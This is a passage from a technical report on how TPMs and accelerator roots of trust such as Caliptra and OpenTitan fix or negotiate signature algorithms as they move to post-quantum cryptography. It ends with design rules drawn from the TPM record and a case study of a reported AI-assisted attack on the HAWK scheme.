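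Intel, AMD and Microsoft may find it easier to add the algorithms because their TPMs run as firmware inside the PC's processor, where they generally have more memory and computing power than a separate chip. These TPMs also ran the Czech study's tests much faster. The draft profile accepts TPMs implemented in hardware, firmware or software. But a firmware TPM also depends on the signatures that protect the processor's own firmware, so adding ML-DSA would not make it quantum-safe if an attacker could still forge those signatures. Intel and Microsoft contributed to profile 1.07, and Infosecurity Magazine also lists STMicroelectronics, which makes separate TPM chips. Their contributions do not commit these companies to upgrading the TPMs they have already sold.

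### Speed on a small processor

wolfSSL has published speeds for a processor closer in power to a TPM's than the boards used in earlier prototypes. In August 2026 Ishikiriyama (2026), in *wolfTPM Firmware TPM*, described running the company's software TPM on an 80 MHz processor inside an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer can configure. The table converts the published rates into times:

| Operation | Operations per second | Time for one |
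|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768, create a key | 21.6 | 0.05 s |
| ML-KEM-768, encapsulate | 17.6 | 0.06 s |
| ML-DSA-44, verify | 8.5 | 0.12 s |
| ML-DSA-44, sign | 1.5 | 0.67 s |
| P-256, create a key | 1.27 | 0.79 s |
| P-256, verify | 0.63 | 1.59 s |

Ishikiriyama emphasises that ML-KEM creates keys about 17 times as fast as P-256 and that ML-DSA verifies signatures about 14 times as fast. Signing speed matters more for quotes, and ML-DSA has little or no advantage in signing. Creating a P-256 signature takes about as much work as creating a P-256 key, so the two schemes probably take about as long to sign. Many TPM chips also have dedicated circuits for elliptic curves, which the benchmarked processor lacks, so ML-DSA may well be slower on a real chip. The benchmark measures only the cryptographic code, not the time needed to send commands and data.

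ML-DSA-44 is also too small to meet profile 1.07 by itself. Signing with ML-DSA-87 uses a matrix of 56 polynomials instead of 16, but needs slightly fewer attempts on average. If the matrix accounts for most of the work, a signature would take about three times as long, or roughly two seconds on this processor. That would be acceptable for a machine that sends one quote an hour, but not for a server that uses its TPM to sign every new connection.

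Memory is the tighter limit. With elliptic curves, ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the software fills about 510 of the 512 kilobytes available, and that is without RSA, which the profile still requires. Among wolfSSL's classical versions, the full set of algorithms, including RSA, takes about 50 kilobytes more than elliptic curves alone. Adding the same amount here would bring the total to about 560 kilobytes, too much for the design as published. A TPM chip that runs its code directly from flash needs less working memory, but its manufacturer also has to fit both old and new algorithms.

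### Migration deadlines and quantum computers

Estimates of the size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå of Sweden's KTH estimated that it would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the qubit estimate to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. Alice & Bob's 2026 estimate of 22,593 counts cat qubits, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures. None of these estimates predicts when anyone will build such a machine.

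Choosing elliptic curves instead of RSA gives little or no protection against quantum computers. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter, and breaking P-256 probably takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA-2048. The SLB 9672's P-384 endorsement key is stronger than its RSA-2048 key against ordinary computers, but owners should plan to replace both.

Governments have set deadlines without waiting for a reliable forecast:

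| Body | Applies to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency (CNSA 2.0) | New equipment for national security systems | Post-quantum algorithms from January 2027, with exceptions |
| US National Security Agency (CNSA 2.0) | Software and firmware signatures in these systems | Only post-quantum algorithms by 2030 |
| NIST (2024 draft) | RSA-2048 and others of similar strength | Deprecated after 2030 |
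| NIST (2024 draft) | All RSA and elliptic-curve signatures and key exchange | Disallowed after 2035 |
| G7 | Finance | Quantum-safe systems by 2034 |

Infosecurity Magazine reported the G7 deadline in January 2026 and a US executive order to speed up the migration in June.

A PQC-ready TPM may not satisfy the strictest of these rules. CNSA 2.0 calls for ML-DSA-87 and ML-KEM-1024, the largest versions, but a TPM can meet profile 1.07 with only ML-DSA-65 and ML-KEM-768. A supplier to the US military therefore has to check which sizes a TPM supports as well as whether it is labelled PQC-ready. For firmware signing, CNSA 2.0 allows XMSS, the scheme Infineon chose in 2022.

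TPMs without post-quantum signatures could remain in use beyond the last of these dates. In 2022 Infineon promised to keep the SLB 9672 available for at least ten years. If a manufacturer puts one in an industrial computer in 2032 and the customer uses it for only four years, the machine will still sign its quotes with RSA or elliptic curves in 2036.

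## 2020 to 2026: How accelerator roots of trust fix or vary their algorithms

Accelerators, the processors such as GPUs that train and run AI models, have their own roots of trust. Their designers must choose whether to fix the algorithms or let them vary, much as the Trusted Computing Group did with the TPM. Companies that rent accelerators in someone else's data centre rely on attestation before they send the machine private data or a valuable model. Two open designs, Caliptra and OpenTitan, can already require a post-quantum signature on firmware alongside an elliptic-curve one. But both store the code for this check in read-only memory, so nobody can add another algorithm to it after the chip leaves the factory.

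### How an accelerator proves what it runs

When an accelerator powers on, it first runs code from its boot ROM, which is part of the chip's circuitry. This code checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, so it needs a public key that an attacker cannot replace. Manufacturers use fuses for this, which are tiny links that permanently change a bit from 0 to 1 when burned. Fuses take up space, so a chip may hold only a hash of the key. The full key comes with the firmware, and the ROM code checks that its hash matches the one in the fuses. A SHA-384 hash needs only 384 fuses, even for an ML-DSA-87 public key of 20,736 bits.

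Many chips get their identity from DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), another Trusted Computing Group standard. The fuses hold a secret unique to the chip, from which the chip derives a further secret for each layer of firmware:

secret_next = HMAC(secret, hash of the next layer)

The chip derives a key pair from each secret. Each key signs a certificate for the next key, and the certificate includes the next layer's measurement. A layer never gets the secrets of the layers before it.

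With DICE, if an attacker changes one bit of the firmware, its hash changes, and so do the secret and the key, so the modified firmware does not get the genuine firmware's key. A TPM's attestation key (AK) stays the same whatever the computer boots, and only the PCR values differ. DICE secrets are random-looking bits, so one secret can produce both a P-384 key and an ML-DSA key, much as a primary seed does in TPM 2.0. But the ROM derives the first keys, so it needs code for each algorithm.

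Software outside the chip can request the measurements over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol from the industry body DMTF. SPDM does negotiate algorithms, unlike TPM 2.0:

1. The requester asks which versions of SPDM the device supports.
2. The requester lists the signature and hash algorithms it supports, and the device picks one of each.
3. The device sends its certificates.
4. The requester sends a nonce, and the device returns its measurements with a signature over both.

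An attacker on the connection could delete the stronger algorithms from the list in the second step. To let the requester detect the change, SPDM has the device sign the negotiation messages when it authenticates itself. This defence fails if the attacker can forge signatures with the weaker algorithm. Once quantum computers can break P-384, supporting ML-DSA as well will not protect a verifier that still accepts P-384.

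The two sides can choose only algorithms that their version of SPDM supports. DMTF added post-quantum algorithms in SPDM 1.4, published in 2025, so a device with an older version needs new firmware before it can offer them.

### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers build into processors, accelerators and network cards. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the code, dates version 1.0 to March 2024 and version 2.0 to July 2025 in its specification.

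In version 1, the ROM checks P-384 signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner. The ROM specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, also describes a fuse that makes the ROM require hash-based LMS signatures as well. Each of these takes

4 (number of the one-time key) + 1,252 (one-time signature) + 4 (type of tree) + 360 (path to the root) = 1,620 bytes

Caliptra's LMS trees have 15 levels, so each allows 32,768 signatures. The vendor can have 32 trees, enough for about a million firmware releases. The limited supply of one-time keys, which makes LMS impractical for a TPM's quotes, is therefore not a problem for signing firmware.

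Version 2 can use ML-DSA-87 in place of LMS. This required a new ROM and a new layout for the manifest, the block of keys, signatures and hashes that comes with the firmware. The manifest in version 1 contained all 36 of the vendor's public keys. Four full ML-DSA keys would have taken 10,368 bytes, so version 2 lists a 48-byte hash of each key and includes only the key in use. The sizes below, in bytes, come from CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the ROM specification for version 2.1, and its predecessor:

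| Part of the manifest | Version 1 | Version 2 with LMS | Version 2 with ML-DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum key in use | 48 | 48, in a field of 2,592 | 2,592 |
| Each post-quantum signature | 1,620 | 1,620, in a field of 4,628 | 4,627, in a field of 4,628 |
| All keys, signatures and related fields | 5,520 | 16,588 | 16,588 |

Both variants of version 2 use the same layout, so the ROM needs only one set of rules for reading the manifest. The shared layout leaves about 11,000 bytes empty in an image signed with LMS, which is small next to a GPU's firmware.

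The specification's fuse map shows which settings the manufacturer makes and which can be made later. According to a note in the document, the map needs updating for version 2.0.

| Item | When somebody sets it |
|---|---|
| Boot ROM, with its signature code | At manufacture |
| The chip's unique secret | At manufacture |
| Hash of the vendor's public keys | At manufacture |
| Choice of LMS or ML-DSA | In the field |
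| Withdrawal of a vendor key | In the field |
| Hash of the owner's public keys | In the field |
| Owner's addition to the chip's secret | In the field |
| Oldest firmware version the chip accepts | In the field |

The choice between LMS and ML-DSA is in effect settled at the factory, so it is less flexible than it looks in this table. The manufacturer burns in the vendor's hash, which covers the list of elliptic-curve keys together with one list of post-quantum keys, either LMS or ML-DSA. If somebody later selected the other algorithm, the chip would reject all of its vendor's firmware.

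Version 1 chips have only P-384 identity keys. New firmware could in principle create an ML-DSA key, but a P-384 key would have to certify it, so an attacker who could break P-384 could certify a false one. Version 2 derives both P-384 and ML-DSA keys from the chip's secret and signs its certificates with both. The manufacturer's certificate for the first key cannot be renewed and runs until the year 9999, so it will still be valid when P-384 is no longer trusted.

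Caliptra stores measurements in 32 PCRs of 384 bits each and supports only SHA-384 in them. This resembles TPM 1.2 more than TPM 2.0, because a PCR's length fixes the hash and no algorithm identifier is stored with the value. SHA-384 has a far larger security margin than SHA-1 did, so the designers may never need to replace it, but doing so would require a new version of Caliptra.

SHA-1 also remains in some use. CHIPS Alliance assumes in its threat model that SHA-1 provides no security, but vendors may still use it for the 20-byte labels that identify keys in certificates. The manifest also uses a 20-byte SHA-1 hash from Git to identify the firmware's source code, but neither use determines whether the chip will run an image.

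### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a separate security chip, so it protects the computer around an accelerator more than the accelerator itself. Nuvoton makes the first commercial version. Google announced in March 2026 (*OpenTitan shipping in production*) that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that it expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later that year.

The chip's ROM checks firmware with P-256 and, if the manufacturer turns the option on, with the hash-based scheme SLH-DSA too. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* gives the storage needed in one-time programmable memory, which works like fuses:

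4 × 68 (P-256 keys) + 4 × 40 (SLH-DSA keys) + 32 (hash of all eight) = 464 bytes

SLH-DSA keys are short enough for the chip to store whole. The factory writes them to memory, then locks it. A separate area stays unlocked and records whether each key is blank, in use or revoked. A key can move only forwards through these states, so an owner can revoke a compromised key in the field but cannot add one.

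zeroRISC, a company that works on OpenTitan, explained the choice of SLH-DSA in *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* in August 2024. The chip might stay in use for as long as 20 years, and nobody can ever change the signature code in its ROM. The developers worried that someone might find a new attack on lattices in that time. They pointed to SIKE, an encryption scheme that had survived years of analysis and reached the late stages of NIST's competition before researchers broke it. They also rejected LMS, whose signatures are about a quarter the size, because restoring an old backup of the signing key could lead a manufacturer to reuse a one-time key. Caliptra's designers made the opposite trade and recommend that vendors create LMS trees on several well-separated signing devices.

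OpenTitan requires both the P-256 and SLH-DSA signatures to pass, because the SLH-DSA code was new and the developers did not want a bug in it to make the chip less secure than before. In *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan*, Philipoom (2024) explains that the ROM must combine the two results into a particular 32-bit number to unlock the flash memory holding the next stage. An ordinary program would end each check with a yes or a no, which an attacker might flip by disturbing the chip's power supply at the right moment.

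A version with 4-bit numbers shows the idea. Let the unlocking number be 1011. A valid P-256 signature produces 0110, a valid SLH-DSA signature produces 0101, and the setting in permanent memory is 1101 if SLH-DSA is off and 1000 if it is on. The ROM combines these numbers with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ:

- option off, P-256 valid: 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011, and the flash unlocks
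- option on, both valid: 0110 ⊕ 0101 ⊕ 1000 = 1011, and the flash unlocks
- option on, only P-256 valid: 0110 ⊕ 1000 = 1110, and the flash stays locked

The developers had to finish the ROM by June 2023, about 14 months before NIST published the SLH-DSA standard. NIST then changed the order of some bytes inside the algorithm, which altered every signature. The ROM in the first chips therefore accepts only signatures from the competition version of the scheme. The developers corrected the code for the next batch, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan's transition to side-channel resilient post-quantum cryptography* describes the first production silicon as compliant with the standard. The mismatch affected only early chips, but it would have been permanent in any that had reached customers.

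The new version checks an SLH-DSA signature in about 9.3 milliseconds. A machine that does this once per boot will hardly notice.

OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* also proposes making the ROM itself changeable, by adding a second ROM area that manufacturers could patch through fuses, at the factory or in the field. Such patches suit small corrections like the one to the byte order. A new signature algorithm would probably need more fuses than a chip can spare, and anyone allowed to patch the ROM could also sabotage it.

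Google says the second generation will support ML-DSA and ML-KEM for secure boot and attestation. In December 2025, the project approved additions to the chip's cryptographic coprocessor for this purpose, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan big number OTBN accelerator hardware extensions for post-quantum cryptography*.

### What NVIDIA, AMD and Google have published

NVIDIA has published less about its roots of trust than the open projects have. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a root of trust on the GPU die, with an identity key stored in fuses. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. NVIDIA's driver opens an SPDM session with the GPU, and customers' programs start only after attestation succeeds. The white paper treats the details of signature algorithms as out of scope, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether an attacker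 with a quantum computer could forge NVIDIA's signature on firmware.

The paper mentions that the driver and the GPU agree on their encryption key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which Shor's algorithm can break. They then encrypt data with 256-bit AES, which is safe from any known quantum attack. An eavesdropper who recorded both the exchange and the data on the cable could therefore work out the AES key later, with a quantum computer able to run Shor's algorithm. Model weights may lose their value before then, but medical records probably won't.

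NVIDIA does name the algorithms for the switches that connect GPUs in its GB200 racks. In March 2026, its documentation listed SHA-384 and P-384 for every component that attests. It listed SPDM 1.1 for most of these components and TPM quotes for the switch's own computer. The SPDM results label the algorithms TPM_ALG_SHA_384 and TPM_ALG_ECDSA_ECC_NIST_P384, names that derive from the Trusted Computing Group's registry.

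NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that the attestation process is identical to the one for the older Hopper GPUs and that developers do not need to change their code. This suggests that the algorithms verifiers use did not change between the two generations.

According to CHIPS Alliance, AMD has committed to putting Caliptra in its server chips, and Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in chips they design for their own clouds. Those could include Google's TPU accelerators, but the specification lists no particular products, so these commitments do not show which accelerators check firmware with a post-quantum signature today.

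### Comparison with the TPM

| | TPM 1.2 | TPM 2.0 | Caliptra 2.x | OpenTitan, first generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data formats | 20-byte digests with no identifier | Identifier with each PCR digest | 48-byte PCRs with no identifier; the manifest names its pair of signatures | SHA-256 for firmware; each SLH-DSA key names its parameters |
| Sizes | Encrypted structures of at most 256 bytes | Larger buffers since 2026 | 4,628 bytes for each post-quantum signature | Room for signatures of about 8 kilobytes |
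| Signing interface | SHA-1 digests for quotes | Digests, and whole messages since 2026 | Signs for other parts of the chip, including over SPDM | Post-quantum attestation planned for the second generation |
| Device identity | RSA-2048 | Any supported algorithm, from a seed | P-384 and ML-DSA-87, from a secret in fuses | Post-quantum keys planned for the second generation |
| Update check | Manufacturer's choice | Manufacturer's choice | P-384 with LMS or ML-DSA-87 | P-256, with SLH-DSA as an option |
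| Removing old algorithms | New specification and new chips | New profile for new chips; owners can turn off PCR banks | Owners and vendors can retire keys; retiring an algorithm takes a new ROM | Same as Caliptra |

The accelerator designs improve on TPM 2.0 most in the update check and least in removing old algorithms. The Trusted Computing Group left the update check to manufacturers, while Caliptra and OpenTitan specify it down to the byte, probably because everything else on the chip depends on it.

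### Design rules from the TPM record

The best-supported rule is to store a hash algorithm identifier with every digest, as TPM 2.0 does and TPM 1.2 did not. Caliptra's PCRs lack this identifier, although certificates in the DICE format include it with each measurement. A verifier that reads only the certificates could therefore move to another hash more easily than software that reads the PCRs.

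Designers should also leave room for larger objects, since SHA-256 did not fit into TPM 1.2's key structures and post-quantum signatures were too large for some of TPM 2.0's buffers. Caliptra 2 has a 256-kibibyte buffer for messages and manifest fields large enough for ML-DSA-87, but its largest signature field could not hold even the smallest standard SLH-DSA signature, which is 7,856 bytes. Designers who may want to use SLH-DSA later need to make room for it before the ROM is final.

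Signing commands should not accept only a short digest, as TPM2_Sign did, because some algorithms need other input. An accelerator that assembles its own measurements before signing avoids the problem, as a TPM does with quotes.

The ROM also needs a second signature algorithm for checking updates, based on different mathematics from the first. The chip should require both signatures, because if either were enough, an attacker would need to break only the weaker algorithm. Infineon's SLB 9672 showed in 2022 that even an inexpensive TPM can check XMSS signatures on its own firmware.

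An unmaintained second algorithm can be worse than having only one. On the Surface Pro 3, an unused SHA-256 bank in the TPM 2.0 let an attacker forge a boot history. OpenTitan's ROM avoids this problem by refusing to start if the SLH-DSA option is on and the SLH-DSA signature is missing.

### The case for one fixed suite

Some designers prefer protocols that offer no choice of algorithms. Jason Donenfeld deliberately gave WireGuard, a widely used protocol for private networks, a single fixed set with no negotiation. If one of the algorithms fails, everybody has to move to a new version. The fixed set also means that the protocol needs less code, administrators cannot choose a weak algorithm, and attackers cannot force a connection to use a weaker one.

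The history of web encryption supports this view. Logjam, an attack published in 2015, tricked browsers and servers into using 512-bit keys, a leftover from US export rules of the 1990s. Both sides supported much stronger keys, but many servers had never disabled the old ones. TPMs provide similar evidence, since the key leaks in Intel's firmware TPMs and the Surface flaw both involved options that TPM 2.0 had added.

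RFC 7696, a 2015 internet guideline by Russ Housley, addresses both dangers, with one section on the harm of too many choices and another on the harm of "picking one true cipher suite". Housley accepts that a fixed suite makes a protocol simpler, but he cites WEP, the first encryption method for Wi-Fi, whose designers tied many details to one cipher. When WEP proved weak, replacing it took a very large effort. He recommends identifying the algorithm in use, supporting few algorithms, and protecting any negotiation against tampering.

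NIST's December 2025 white paper on crypto agility leans further towards replaceable algorithms. It defines agility as the ability to replace algorithms while systems keep running securely, but acknowledges that more options add complexity and places to attack.

WireGuard's approach depends on people being able to install the next version, which for a boot ROM means a new chip. TPM 1.2 in effect had a fixed suite, which the Trusted Computing Group replaced by releasing TPM 2.0. Microsoft did not require TPM 2.0 in new PCs until eleven years after the attack on SHA-1. The general move from SHA-1 to SHA-256 was faster, but Wiesmaier, Geißler and colleagues (2021) report in *On PQC Migration and Crypto-Agility* that it still took more than five years. They attribute the delay to the time vendors and administrators needed to update products, since the specifications and code were ready quickly.

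The two approaches suit different parts of an accelerator. The ROM's check has one signer and one verifier, usually controlled by the same company, so it has little need for a choice of algorithms. Caliptra 2 offers two fixed pairs of algorithms and no negotiation, which is close to what Donenfeld would recommend. Attestation has many verifiers, which upgrade at different times. D'Onghia and Lioy consider agility desirable for attestation signatures because the best algorithm depends on the use. SPDM provides this agility, but weak algorithms must then be retired in every verifier.

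### Testing the rules against the HAWK attack

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack while working with one researcher. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys in bits, so a key meant to withstand about 2^128 operations would withstand only about 2^64. Ivezic reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, after it had survived two years of expert review.

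Nobody had deployed HAWK, but a chip designer would have had good reasons to choose it. Its signatures are much shorter than ML-DSA's, and it does not need the floating-point arithmetic that makes FN-DSA awkward on small processors. If a company had put HAWK in an accelerator's ROM in 2025 as the only check on firmware, it could not have withdrawn the algorithm from chips already sold. Attackers would have had the rest of the chips' working lives to make the attack easier, and a single forged signature could have worked on every chip of that model.

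If the ROM had also required P-384, the attacker would have had to break both. That would have been enough in 2026, but P-384 will fail when large quantum computers arrive. A Caliptra chip that uses P-384 and ML-DSA would have the same problem if someone found a serious attack on ML-DSA. A ROM that required ML-DSA together with LMS or SLH-DSA would be safer, because a break in one would still leave a post-quantum check. Caliptra 2's ROM has code for both ML-DSA and LMS, but its manifest allows only one of them at a time.

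The attack on HAWK shows that two years of review is too little for an algorithm that nobody can replace. It also strengthens OpenTitan's argument for hash-based signatures in the ROM, especially if AI models make this kind of cryptanalysis easier. The attack does not by itself weaken ML-DSA, which relies on a different lattice problem and has had far more scrutiny since its designers submitted it to NIST in 2017.

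### Where the comparison with TPMs fails

Data centres replace accelerators sooner than offices and factories replace computers that contain TPMs. Cloud companies typically write off servers over five or six years, and an old GPU may cost more in electricity than its output is worth. A fixed algorithm therefore does less harm in an accelerator, as long as designers review the choice of algorithms for each generation. But retired chips can be resold, and Caliptra's design allows for this by letting a new owner install their own keys. An accelerator sold in 2026 with only P-384 could easily still be working in 2032, two years after the NSA's deadline for post-quantum firmware signatures in national security systems.

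A single company can also control far more of the system. For TPM 2.0, chip makers, PC makers, operating system developers and verifiers all had to change algorithms separately. NVIDIA makes the GPU, signs its firmware, runs an attestation service, and publishes both the expected measurements and the status of certificates. It could switch all of these to ML-DSA in one release if the chips supported it. That would be quicker than any change the Trusted Computing Group could arrange, but customers would depend on one company's timing. NVIDIA is no longer the only verifier, because Intel's Trust Authority service can also attest H100 and B200 GPUs (Intel, 2026). Each additional verifier gives customers more independence but slows a change of algorithm.

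Cost is a weak reason to leave an algorithm out of an accelerator. The TPM's designers had only about a dollar per PC to spend, whereas a large GPU sells for tens of thousands of dollars. CHIPS Alliance puts the area of Caliptra at about a quarter of a square millimetre, which is roughly 0.03% of a large GPU's area of about 800 square millimetres. Even if a second post-quantum algorithm doubled Caliptra's size, Caliptra would still occupy less than a thousandth of the chip.
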